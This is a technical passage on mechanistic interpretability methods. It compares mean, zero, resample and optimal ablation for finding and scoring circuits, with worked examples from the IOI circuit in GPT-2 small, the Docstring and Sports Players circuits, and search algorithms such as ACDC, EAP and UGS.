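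The case for a single cause is weaker. A straight line shows how much a component responds, but not how. An attention head can respond by attending to different positions and an MLP neuron by changing its activation, and both could produce a straight line. Almost any smooth response also looks straight over a small enough range.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This seems to count against Rushing and Nanda, but normalization could matter more under zero and mean ablation, which usually shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues swapped one ordinary activation for another, which doesn't necessarily shorten it.

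The authors state several limits of their own:

- The main experiments cover one task and read the answer at one token. Whether the law explains self-repair outside IOI is a question they leave to future work.
- The IOI test has ten heads in one model, and the count of seven depends on a technical choice. With the reference convention from the true-or-false experiments, all ten heads pass.
- The fits rely heavily on the clean run. Without it, two of the heads that should respond no longer pass, and one that comes too early to respond does.
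- They can't rule out a component that does nothing in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Such a component would be a true backup.

The older view still holds for self-repair in general. For IOI, though, a standing response explains most of the behavior that seemed to require a backup mechanism, and researchers can measure that response before they ablate anything.

### A case where the methods agree

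Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", which a model should continue with 7. In Gemma-2 9B they found six attention heads that together add the extra 1. They ablated all six with matched donor prompts, which had the same sums with ordinary answers ("1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=").

With 16 examples in the prompt, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. After the ablation, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads changed little. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with zeros, and with means over 100 ordinary addition prompts taken at the final "=". In both cases, the model again gave the ordinary sum every time.

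The agreement is good evidence that the model needs these heads to add the extra 1. It is weaker evidence that the replacements are interchangeable. The mean and the donors both came from ordinary addition, so neither carried the instruction to add 1. A mean over off-by-one prompts would have preserved that instruction and might have left the behavior intact. Scores of 0% and 100% also don't measure whether one replacement moved the logits further than another. And because the experiment removed six heads together, the methods might still disagree on a single head.

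### A case where mean ablation barely separates heads

*Thinking Sparks!* looked for attention heads that become important when a model learns to reason at length. In a pilot test on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the researchers mean-ablated five such heads and, separately, five heads active only in the base model's circuits. Each ablation lowered the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 60 to about 50.

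The two groups may matter equally for those problems, but the researchers suspected the reference set. Its solutions vary widely in length, content and stage of reasoning, so an average at a given position mixes unlike things and may do similar damage whichever group it replaces. The researchers switched to zero ablation for the main experiments.

Zero ablation did not clearly separate the two groups on that benchmark either. Removing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while removing the base-model heads lowered it to 53.0, so the heads supposedly specialized for reasoning mattered less. Removing a third group, taken from circuits for trivia questions, brought the score to zero. The main experiments removed between five and ten heads at a time, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the pilot's. The researchers left resample ablation to future work, so the pilot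 can't show whether it would have separated the groups.

### What a disagreement indicates

When mean and resample ablation give the same head different scores, the researcher should first check that both used the same reference prompts and clean prompts. If the scores still differ, the scores for individual donors are more informative than the average across donors.

For a neuron, the researcher can calculate each donor's dose and plot the score against it. A head's output is a vector, so its dose needs a projection onto the difference between the partner's output and the clean one:

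λ(v) = 2(m − v)·Δ / ‖Δ‖²

If the points fall on a line, the donors' scores differ because the donors carry different amounts of the relevant signal, and the score at λ = 0 estimates the effect of removing that signal. If donors with similar doses give very different scores, something else in their activations, such as the names from an ABC sentence, is affecting the output. If the plot bends, the average score over donors will differ from the score at the mean activation, even with unlimited data.

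A component that scores low under mean ablation but high under resampling from random donors has two common explanations. The donors may be supplying a wrong answer, and then the damage should be concentrated among donors whose dose is well below 0. Or the mean may have triggered a fallback, as in the three-module example, and then donors with doses near 0 should also do little damage. More damage under the mean than under random donors suggests that the mean is an unusual value for later layers or that many donors share the clean prompt's answer.

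Even when mean ablation and resample ablation give similar scores, both can understate how much a head matters, because later components may compensate for its removal. To check for this, the researcher can ablate the head while holding the later components at their clean activations, and compare the drop with the ordinary score. If the head adds 2 to the metric and later components make up 1.5 of that when it is ablated, the ordinary score is 0.5, and the drop with later components held fixed is 2.

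## Testing a known circuit with each replacement

Wang and colleagues used matched ABC donors to find the IOI circuit, but they scored it with template means and got 87%. When researchers later varied the test, the same circuit scored 22% in one version and about 150% in another.

### How path patching found the circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for heads that directly influence the parts they had already identified. To measure the direct influence of a head h on a receiver r, they did the following:

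1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on its matched donor, and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with h's output taken from the donor and every other attention head frozen at its clean output. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Save the value that r takes in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with r set to the saved value, let everything after r recompute, and record the change in the logit difference.

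The frozen heads block every route that passes through another head, so the change reflects only the direct connection from h to r.

With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these were classed as name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these were classed as negative name movers. The next receiver was the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine what a head looks for, and patching identified the S-inhibition heads. Using the S-inhibition heads' values, which carry the content a head moves, identified the duplicate-token and induction heads. Using the induction heads' keys, which queries are matched against, identified the previous-token heads.

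Wang and colleagues also ran tests on the heads that didn't use donors. In one, they calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence that name movers copy names therefore doesn't depend on the choice of replacement.

### The 87% score and two further tests

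The circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. Name mover 9.9 belongs to it only at the final "to". On the 14-token Mary and John prompt, GPT-2 small produces 144 × 14 = 2,016 head outputs. With one position per head, the test keeps 26 of them and replaces the other 1,990 with means. Over many prompts, this lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of its original value.

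A high faithfulness score doesn't show that the circuit is the right one. Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's. The smaller circuit would be better if faithfulness were the only test, so they added tests of completeness and minimality.

For completeness, they removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results:

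incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the model. If the model copes without K but the circuit does not, then the model has a substitute that the circuit lacks. For random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, the gap was small for their circuit and much larger for the smaller one. But when they searched for the worst sets, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. The smaller circuit did about equally badly on this search.

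To test minimality, the researchers looked for a situation in which each head in the circuit matters. They removed some of the other heads, then removed the head in question and measured the further change in the logit difference. Every head changed it by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low, about 0.04 logits, and the researchers could choose which other heads to remove so that each head would meet it.

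All of these tests left the MLPs intact. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 87% score is for the 26 heads together with all twelve MLPs.

### Repeating the test

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the details of the faithfulness test. For mean ablation, they computed the means over 100 ABC prompts. For resample ablation, they also used ABC prompts as donors.

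| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
| --- | --- |
| Donors instead of means | Lower |
| Edge ablation instead of node ablation | Higher, close to 150% at the circuit's own token positions |
| No distinction between token positions | Lower |
| More ABC prompts in each mean | Higher |
| BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| A percentage for each prompt, then an average | Higher |

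In an ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In a BABA prompt it comes second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

Resampling gives a lower score even though an ABC donor pushes the output toward neither "Mary" nor "John". The donors' effects on the logit difference would largely average out if the rest of the model were linear, but the kept heads compute attention with a nonlinear function. Suppose a name mover's attention score is 4 higher for "Mary" than for "John", which gives "Mary" 98% of its attention. If donor noise raises or lowers that gap by 3 equally often, "Mary" gets 99.9% of the attention in one case and 73% in the other. Her average share falls to 87%, even though the noise averages to zero in the attention scores. This mechanism would lower the average logit difference,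 but Miller and colleagues did not test whether it caused the drop.

For node ablation, a t-test gave p = 0.00001, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. For edge ablation, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Scores on single prompts varied so much that a real difference could be hard to detect, so this result doesn't show that the replacements are equivalent for edges.

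### Nodes, edges and token positions

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a graph, with connections between particular heads, but their faithfulness test kept or removed whole heads. In effect, they tested a circuit with more connections than the one they proposed. For example, the test kept the connection between a previous-token head and a name mover because both heads are in the circuit, although the graph doesn't connect them.

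Miller and colleagues also cut these extra connections, and the score rose from below 100% to around 150%, so on balance the extra connections had been reducing the correct name's lead. One possible cause is the connection from the name movers to negative name mover 10.7, which lowers the logit of "Mary" in response to their signal. If edge ablation cuts that connection, 10.7 no longer responds, and "Mary" gains a larger lead than in the intact model. Miller and colleagues find the high score concerning because the test with edges and specific positions matches the original hypothesis most closely.

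Positions matter for a similar reason. A circuit head can be useful at one position and unhelpful at another. The IOI circuit scored consistently lower when Miller and colleagues did not distinguish between positions, which suggests that its heads' activity elsewhere in the sentence does not always help produce the correct answer.

### The size of the ABC set

The score rises with the number of ABC prompts in each mean. Miller and colleagues reproduced the original 87% with only about four prompts per mean. They think such a small mean keeps traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

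The public code may explain why Wang and colleagues' means covered only about seven prompts per template. It divides the requested number of prompts among the templates, so a request for 100 prompts would give each of the 15 templates fewer than seven. Miller and colleagues suspect that the original code, a different codebase, did the same. With either four or seven prompts per template, part of the missing 13% probably comes from noise in the means rather than from heads left out of the circuit.

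### Two prompts, two percentages

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. One can also calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. For example, with two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 160% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.05 | 117.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 3.05/3.5, or 87%, but the average of the ratios is 117.5%. Let m be the full model's logit difference on a prompt and r the share that the circuit recovers. Then

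E[mr] / E[m] = E[r] + Cov(m, r) / E[m]

The left side is the ratio of averages, which gives more weight to prompts with a large m. It equals the average of the ratios only when m and r are uncorrelated. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the ratios instead, so the circuit must recover a larger share on prompts where the full model's preference is weak.

Dividing prompt by prompt also produces extreme values. If the full model had a logit difference of 0.01 on prompt 2 and the circuit had 0.61, the circuit would still be only 0.6 logits too high, but its score would be 6,100%. The average of the two percentages would exceed 3,000%, while the ratio of averages would be 85%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

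Even ignoring outliers, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average can differ from it on most individual prompts. In the two-prompt example, the circuit's logit difference is 1.5 too low on one prompt and 0.6 too high on the other. These errors partly cancel, so the average error is −0.45, or 13% of the model's logit difference, while the average size of the error is 1.05, or 30%.

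One researcher who later reviewed the IOI paper noted that the circuit does poorly on this second measure, but still preferred the average logit difference because an explanation of why a model does well shouldn't have to reproduce its noise. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain success, but errors on individual prompts matter for predicting when the model will fail.

### Variengien's causal-scrubbing test

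Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. He kept the circuit's attention heads at their proposed positions and separated their queries, keys and values. As in the original paper, he let the MLPs along the circuit's paths work normally. All other paths received activations from a donor with the same template but a random subject and indirect object.

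The average logit difference was 1.854, or about 50% of the original. When he kept only direct interactions between the heads inside the circuit, it fell to 0.831, or 22%. The standard deviation was 2.127 in both cases. With 100 samples, the standard error of each average is about 0.21, so the drop to 50% is far too large to be sampling noise. The results for individual samples were much less reliable. If they followed a normal distribution, the wrong name would have the higher logit in about 19% of samples in the first experiment and 35% in the second.

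Variengien suggested that the scores were so far below 87% because resampling is more destructive than mean ablation here, and because causal scrubbing selects paths instead of whole heads. In the original test, for example, a name mover could still receive the induction heads' correct output at the second "John", even though the proposed circuit did not include that path.

The edge ablations make the second reason less convincing. They also cut connections that the original test had kept, yet the score went up, so a stricter test doesn't always give a lower score. The two experiments use different donors and separate the paths differently, so we can't tell which difference reversed the effect.

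The donors in Variengien's test also contained a repeated name, unlike ABC prompts. If the names were in the same order as in the clean prompt, the donors could supply some of the position signal the task needs, so ABC donors might have given an even lower score. He concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behavior, but that many other paths matter too.

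### Docstring

Miller and colleagues repeated their tests on a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had described in 2023. The circuit comes from a small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model reads a Python function and part of its docstring, the text that documents the function. If the parameters include "file", "run" and "client" in that order, and the docstring has described "file" and "run", the model should continue with "client".

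Heimersheim and Janiak resampled whole heads without distinguishing between token positions. Their circuit gave the correct parameter on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. With these accuracies, the circuit and the model could both be right on the same prompt in as few as 14% of cases.

Miller and colleagues found that accuracy after edge ablation was much higher when they used mean activations than when they used activations from donor prompts. The donor prompts have the same format but different parameter names, which are among the wrong answers in the test. A donor can therefore raise the score of a particular wrong parameter, whereas a mean spreads this effect over many names. This affects accuracy because the model fails a prompt if even one wrong parameter scores higher than the correct one.

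For the Docstring circuit, distinguishing between positions had the opposite effect from IOI. Accuracy dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues kept each part of the circuit only at its specified positions. They conclude that the circuit performs important computation at positions that its description leaves out. The original test did not reveal this because it left the heads intact at every position in the prompt.

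### Sports Players

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Given "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and then "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of", the model should continue with "football". The answer is always football, basketball or baseball, and accuracy is measured over only these three options.

Miller and colleagues first overwrote the whole model. Accuracy was about 33% with means, the level of random guessing, because a mean over many players carries no information about the one in the prompt. Accuracy was 0% with donors, because each donor names a player of a different sport. For example, if the prompt names Phil Simms and the donor names Babe Ruth, the model outputs "baseball", which is wrong for Simms.

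The 0% comes from the rule for choosing donors rather than from resampling in general. If the researchers had drawn players at random and the three sports were equally common, a third of the donors would have played the correct sport. A model that always gave the donor's sport would then score 33%, the same as with mean ablation.

The circuit also fell to 0% under resampling but did far better under mean ablation, so the donor's sport, arriving through the ablated connections, overrode whatever the circuit contributed. This doesn't contradict the original study, which was trying to locate where the model looks up the sport, not to find every part needed to produce the answer. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, both replacements destroyed performance, which indicates that the model needs the circuit.

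Miller and colleagues describe the original study's method as resampling in one place and mean ablation in another. This inconsistency doesn't affect their own comparison, because they ran both methods.

### One IOI circuit or several?

The gap between ABBA and BABA prompts probably comes from how the model and the circuit process the clean prompts, not from the replacement values. An ABC prompt has no repeated name, so it belongs to neither order, and a mean over enough ABC prompts is the same for both.

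*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt, without using donors or mean activations. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would push the head's attention to a given token below a threshold. It then repeats the search for the heads that wrote those signals.

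They built 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders, with 100 examples of each combination, and traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by how many connections and signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into ABBA and BABA families, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped mainly by wording. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

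Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's families, but the signals that guide its attention point in partly opposite directions. In BABA prompts, the correct name is the second of the two, and four earlier heads mark it with a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair". In ABBA prompts, the correct name comes first, so this signal can't identify it, and more general cues about sentence structure guide 9.9's attention instead. A language model wrote the labels, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

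These results may explain the gap that Miller and colleagues found. If the model uses two mechanisms, one set of heads and positions may not capture both equally well. But nobody has yet shown that the difference in signals causes the difference in scores.

Circuits for different prompts in a task overlap heavily, which seems to favor a single circuit, but much of the overlap reflects components that the model uses across tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defined a task's core as the components that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits, and measured how much of each prompt's circuit belongs to that core. Across six tasks, including IOI, and five newer models, the median was 88.6% with one of its two search methods. However, ablating a task's own core lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's core.

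In the paper, the median overlap fell to 3.9% when measured over single MLP neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs. The overlap thus depends on how finely a researcher divides the model. The model can use most of the same heads and MLPs for different prompts while using different neurons or sending different signals through the same heads.

The size of the circuit also depends on the test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) used donors that differ from the clean IOI prompt only in which name is repeated, and swapped in every combination of heads from a set of 14 on 2,048 pairs of prompts. In GPT-2 small, no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three heads were enough to pass the paper's threshold of 0.9. In each of five models with different random seeds, two heads were enough. Three heads can be enough in this test, compared with the 26 in Wang and colleagues'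 circuit, because the rest of the model stays intact and can act on the swapped signal.

### Scores above 100%, below 0% or with a wide spread

A score of 150% is as far from the full model as a score of 50%. On IOI, 150% means a logit difference of about 5.3 instead of the model's 3.56, so the circuit gives the correct name about 210 times the probability of the other name, compared with 35 times for the model. A researcher who sees such a score should look for components or connections outside the circuit that lower the logit difference, restore them in groups and see which ones bring the score back down.

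The prompts can also cause high scores. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that also repeat the correct name, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. On these prompts, the model's logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* (2024) reports that the IOI circuit outperforms the full model on variants of the task, through a mechanism that doesn't appear on ordinary IOI prompts. New circuits found for two of these variants used all the same components as the original and shared 92% and 85% of their edges with it. A score above 100% can therefore mean that the circuit avoids mistakes the model makes, and so explains those mistakes poorly.

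Below 0%, the circuit prefers the wrong name, but how bad that is depends on the replacement. With ABC prompts, overwriting every head should leave a logit difference near 0, so a clearly negative score means that the kept heads are working against the answer. With donors that swap the two names, overwriting everything should give about −3.56, or −100%. A circuit that scores 0% in that test has already cancelled the donor's signal. To take this into account, a researcher can measure the fully ablated model and rescale:

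recovered share = (F − F₀) / (M − F₀)

where F, F₀ and M are the average logit differences of the circuit, the fully ablated model and the intact model. In the example with swapped names, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 recovers half of the distance. The same correction puts chance accuracy at zero when a researcher tests the Sports Players circuit with means. A negative percentage on a single prompt can also mean that the full model was wrong and the circuit was right, since the denominator is then negative.

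When scores vary widely, a scatter plot of the circuit's logit difference against the model's on each prompt is more useful than a list of percentages, because percentages exaggerate the circuit's errors on prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero. Separating the points by name order and wording can reveal that the model uses different circuits for different kinds of prompts. Under resampling, some of the scatter also comes from the choice of donor prompts.

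Errors need a separate plot because they are rare. GPT-2 small made 640 errors on the 60,000 IOI prompts in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. A circuit that always chose the correct name would agree with the model on almost 99% of these prompts without reproducing any of its mistakes.

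## Searching for a circuit with each replacement

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, one receiver at a time. Search algorithms automate this work by ablating each connection or estimating the effect of ablating it. The choice of replacement therefore affects which connections the circuit includes as well as how the finished circuit scores. From experiments on toy models, Miller and colleagues conclude that the optimal circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher also specifies the ablation method and the metric.

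### ACDC tests one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole model and removes the edges that make little difference:

1. Run the intact model on the clean prompts and save its predictions. Run it on a donor for each clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Start at the output and work backwards towards the input.
3. At each edge, give the receiving component the sender's donor activation instead of the clean one. Leave all earlier removals in place.
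4. Measure the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the new ones.
5. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

The same steps work with zeros or means, but the edges then have different effects. Suppose each edge adds one number to the output, and the damage is the average squared change in the output. If that number has mean μ and variance v over the prompts, the damage is

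zero ablation: μ² + v

mean ablation: v

random donor: 2v

The random donor gives 2v because both the clean value and the donor's value vary. In the table, the matched donor changes only the names. Bold marks the edges that a search with a threshold of 1 would keep.

| What the edge carries | μ | v | Zero | Mean | Random donor | Matched donor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: the same value on every prompt | 2 | 0 | **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
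| B: the place, such as "store" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **1.2** | 0 |
| C: a constant plus the place | 1 | 0.4 | **1.4** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D: the names | 0 | 3 | **3** | **3** | **6** | **6** |

Zero ablation keeps A, C and D, while a random donor keeps B and D. Means and matched donors keep only D.

In this linear example, means and random donors disagree only because of scale, so doubling the threshold for donors makes the two circuits identical. Such a difference in scale could matter a great deal in a real model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC with a series of thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next, and moving one step up or down from the chosen threshold changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three. A researcher who compares circuits found with means and with donors should therefore match them by size, since the same τ isn't equally strict for both.

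Edges can also interact, and then no change of threshold makes the circuits agree. Suppose two edges each carry a signal of 1, and the model answers correctly as long as the total is at least 1. If the mean is 0, ACDC removes one edge without harm and then keeps the other. If the donor's signal is −1 on each edge, removing either edge lowers the total to 0, so ACDC keeps both.

### Attribution patching estimates the effects

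Testing every edge is slow. The graph that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters has 80,581 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses a gradient to estimate all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (ã − a(x)) · ∇m

Here ã is the replacement, a(x) is the clean activation, and ∇m is the rate at which the measure m changes as the receiving component's input changes. The researcher scores every edge using one run on the clean prompt, one on the donor and one backward pass, then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

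The estimate is linear in ã, so averaging it over random donors gives (μ − a(x)) · ∇m, which is the estimate for mean ablation. Plain EAP therefore gives both methods the same scores, apart from sampling noise. The equality fails if the researcher takes the absolute value for each donor before averaging, because donors that raise the score no longer cancel donors that lower it. It also fails for matched donors, whose average depends on the clean prompt.

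The shortcut is less accurate where the model's response is nonlinear. For example, a name mover might give "Mary" 98% of its attention because the attention score for "Mary" is 4 higher than the score for "John". If an ABC replacement removes that whole gap, the share for "Mary" falls to 50%, a drop of 48 percentage points. The gradient at a gap of 4 predicts a drop of only 7 points, because small changes in the gap barely affect attention there.

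EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several states between the clean and replaced ones. With five evenly spaced states, the estimate for this example is again 48 points. The donor now determines where the gradient is measured, so averaging the estimates over random donors can give a different result from using the donors' mean.

### Mask training blends the two activations

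A third family of methods considers all edges together. Each edge gets a coefficient α between 0 and 1, and the receiving component reads

α · a(x) + (1 − α) · ã

The edge carries its clean activation at α = 1 and the replacement at α = 0. Training adjusts the coefficients to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while a penalty pushes down the number of edges.

For values of α in between, the replacement changes what later components read during training. Splitting each activation into the average μ and a departure δ, as before, gives

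with a mean: μ + α · δ(x)

with a donor: μ + α · δ(x) + (1 − α) · δ(x′)

At α = 0.5, mixing in a mean leaves the information about "Mary" at half strength, while mixing in an ABC donor adds half-strength information about three other names.

Li and Janson developed uniform gradient sampling (UGS) to avoid settling on such blends. UGS keeps an estimate θ of the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. On each training example, it draws α from the whole range between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and otherwise sets α to exactly 0 or 1. It therefore samples blends most often for edges whose place in the circuit is least certain. When θ = 0.5, α is a blend 25% of the time and takes each extreme value 37.5% of the time. When θ = 0.9, α is a blend only 9% of the time.

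The search algorithm can matter as much as the replacement. With matched donors on IOI, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges whose KL divergence from the full model was 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about twice as many edges.

### The X-Proportion model

Researchers can't check a search on GPT-2 against the true circuit, because nobody knows it. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr models, tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a short program instead of learned. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

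The model has two layers, but it uses only the MLP in the first layer and the single attention head in the second. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to that head. It carries both the characters and their positions, but the program uses only the positions. The head needs them to determine which characters come earlier. If it averaged over all five characters each time, for instance, it would output 0.4 at every position.

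Zero ablation deletes the information about positions, so the circuit must include the edge. A donor such as z, w, w, y, x has different characters in the same five positions, so resampling preserves everything the head uses, and the circuit can omit the edge. The circuit can also omit it under mean ablation if the researcher computes a separate mean for each position. A single mean over all positions would erase the differences between them, so the circuit would need the edge.

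Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods on this model: ACDC, Subnetwork Probing (which trains a mask), and Head Importance Scoring (which uses gradients). All three used resampling or an approximation to it, but the "ground truth" circuit contained the edges that zero ablation requires, and none of the methods recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues replaced those edges with the ones that resampling requires, and all three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. They got the same result on a second Tracr model, which reverses its input.

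For ACDC, only the standard of comparison had changed. Miller and colleagues had also altered the other two methods, which originally scored whole components and then kept every edge between two important ones. Two components can each be important even if the edge between them does nothing, so the original versions might have been unable to rank edges correctly with any replacement.

Perfect recovery here means that a search finds the edges that are necessary under its own replacement. It doesn't establish that resampling is the right choice for X-Proportion. That depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. The same problem affects any benchmark that scores a search by its overlap with a published circuit. A search that uses mean ablation can score lower for omitting an edge that is necessary only under resample or zero ablation.

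### Why IOI searches can return different circuits

The known behavior of the heads on IOI suggests several ways the replacement could change a circuit. These are arguments about what a search would do, except where a measurement is given.

With means or donors from ABC prompts, the ablated components already supply the information that a name comes next, so the search doesn't have to find the mechanism that produces it. With replacements from IOI prompts, they also supply the information that some name is repeated, so edges that carry only that information are no longer needed. Li and Janson's component scores suggest that using IOI prompts instead of ABC prompts usually makes little difference for single components. For the median component, the best constant did about a third as much damage as a mean, whether the mean came from IOI prompts or from prompts with unrelated names.

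In the earlier example with two of the four S-inhibition heads ablated, "Mary" received 88% of a name mover's attention when the replacement carried no signal, and an average of 74% with one shared IOI donor whose names were equally likely to be in either order. A search that accepted any share above 80% would drop the two heads in the first case and have to put at least one back in the second. Donors can therefore make a circuit larger, because the kept heads have to outweigh conflicting signals from the ablated ones.

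Self-repair makes the name movers look less important than they are when a search tests them one at a time, because backup heads compensate for the one removed. It also makes the result depend on the order of testing. A backup head looks dispensable while the main name movers are in place but becomes essential if the search has already removed them. ACDC never revisits a decision, so if mean ablation puts a name mover's effect just under the threshold and resample ablation puts it just over, the choice of replacement can affect the rest of the circuit.

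A search that uses logit difference would remove an edge if ablating it only raised the logit of a donor's name, because the metric ignores that rise. A search that uses KL divergence would keep the edge. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a logit of 16.0, "John" 12.5 and "Gary" 10.0, and a donor raises Gary's to 15.5. The KL divergence over these three names is about 0.45, hundreds of times the thresholds in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, so ACDC would keep the edge. It would keep it only because inserting the donor's name does harm, even if the edge doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". If the effects of 100 donors that each favor a different name simply averaged, ablating with their mean would raise each name's logit by 0.055, and the KL divergence would be close to zero.

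### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's alternative to both replacements starts from a question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved on the task without this component? They measure performance by how closely the ablated model's predictions match those of the full model. "Without" means that the replacement can't depend on the clean prompt, and nothing else in the model may change. Among all replacements that satisfy these conditions, they choose the constant

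a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(x; do(a(x) = a)), M(x))]

where L is the loss, here a KL divergence, and the average runs over the task's prompts. The component's importance is the loss that remains at a*.

No zero, mean or random donor can give a lower expected loss. Let g(a) be the expected loss for a constant a. Zero and the mean are constants, so their losses are values of g, and a* is where g is smallest. A random donor draws its activation independently of the clean prompt, so its expected loss is an average of values of g. An average can't be less than the minimum:

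E[g(ã)] ≥ g(a*)

The proof doesn't cover matched donors, because they depend on the clean prompt.

The two methods can produce very different error rates. Suppose a component outputs 0 on eight prompts out of ten and 10 on the other two, and the model switches to a different answer whenever that output exceeds 1. The mean is 2, so mean ablation always triggers the switch and gives the wrong answer on 80% of prompts. Resample ablation, which uses the component's output from a random prompt, gives the wrong answer 32% of the time. Replacing the output with 0 gives the wrong answer on only 20% of prompts, the minimum possible without knowing which kind of prompt the model has received. Li and Janson call any error above that minimum spoofing.

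There is no formula for a* in a real model, so Li and Janson start with the mean and improve it by gradient descent. This gives them one vector for each component, which they use on every prompt.

### What optimal ablation measured on IOI

Li and Janson scored each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small under six replacements. They ranked the components and compared each ranking with the one from matched donors, which they consider the best older method when suitable pairs exist.

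| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with matched donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random IOI donor | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched donor | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

If the later layers were linear and the loss were a squared error, the best constant would be the mean. Both would then do damage v, and a random donor would do 2v, so the best constant's damage would be 100% of the mean's and 50% of the random donor's. The measured shares are about a third of those. Random donors still do roughly twice as much damage as means, but most of the damage under both comes from something the linear calculation leaves out.

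The means and the random donors do very different amounts of damage, but they rank the components about equally well by this standard. We therefore can't infer much from the difference in damage about which heads a search would put first. The optimal constant's ranking is closer to that of the matched donors. This counts in its favor only if the matched donors give the right ranking, and Li and Janson argue that the matched donors' scores also contain some spoofing. For the median component, the optimal constant did less damage than a matched donor, even though it deletes at least as much information.

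To find circuits, Li and Janson trained the constants together with a UGS mask. ACDC and EAP can't train the constants efficiently, because the best constants depend on which other edges are missing, so each candidate circuit would need its own training run. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best one under matched donors, 62% less than under means and 88% less than under random donors. The losses below are scaled so that the loss under optimal ablation is 1.

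| Replacement in the search and the test | Remaining loss |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal constant | 1 |
| Matched donor | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.6 |
| Random donor | 8.3 |

The proof applies to any set of edges, so optimal ablation must do at least as well as means and random donors at every size, provided the search and the training succeed. For these comparisons, the experiment adds only the size of the gap. The proof did not guarantee optimal ablation's advantage over matched donors or the gap between means and random donors. The latter gap is a factor of about 3.2, whereas the linear calculation with a shared donor gives 2.

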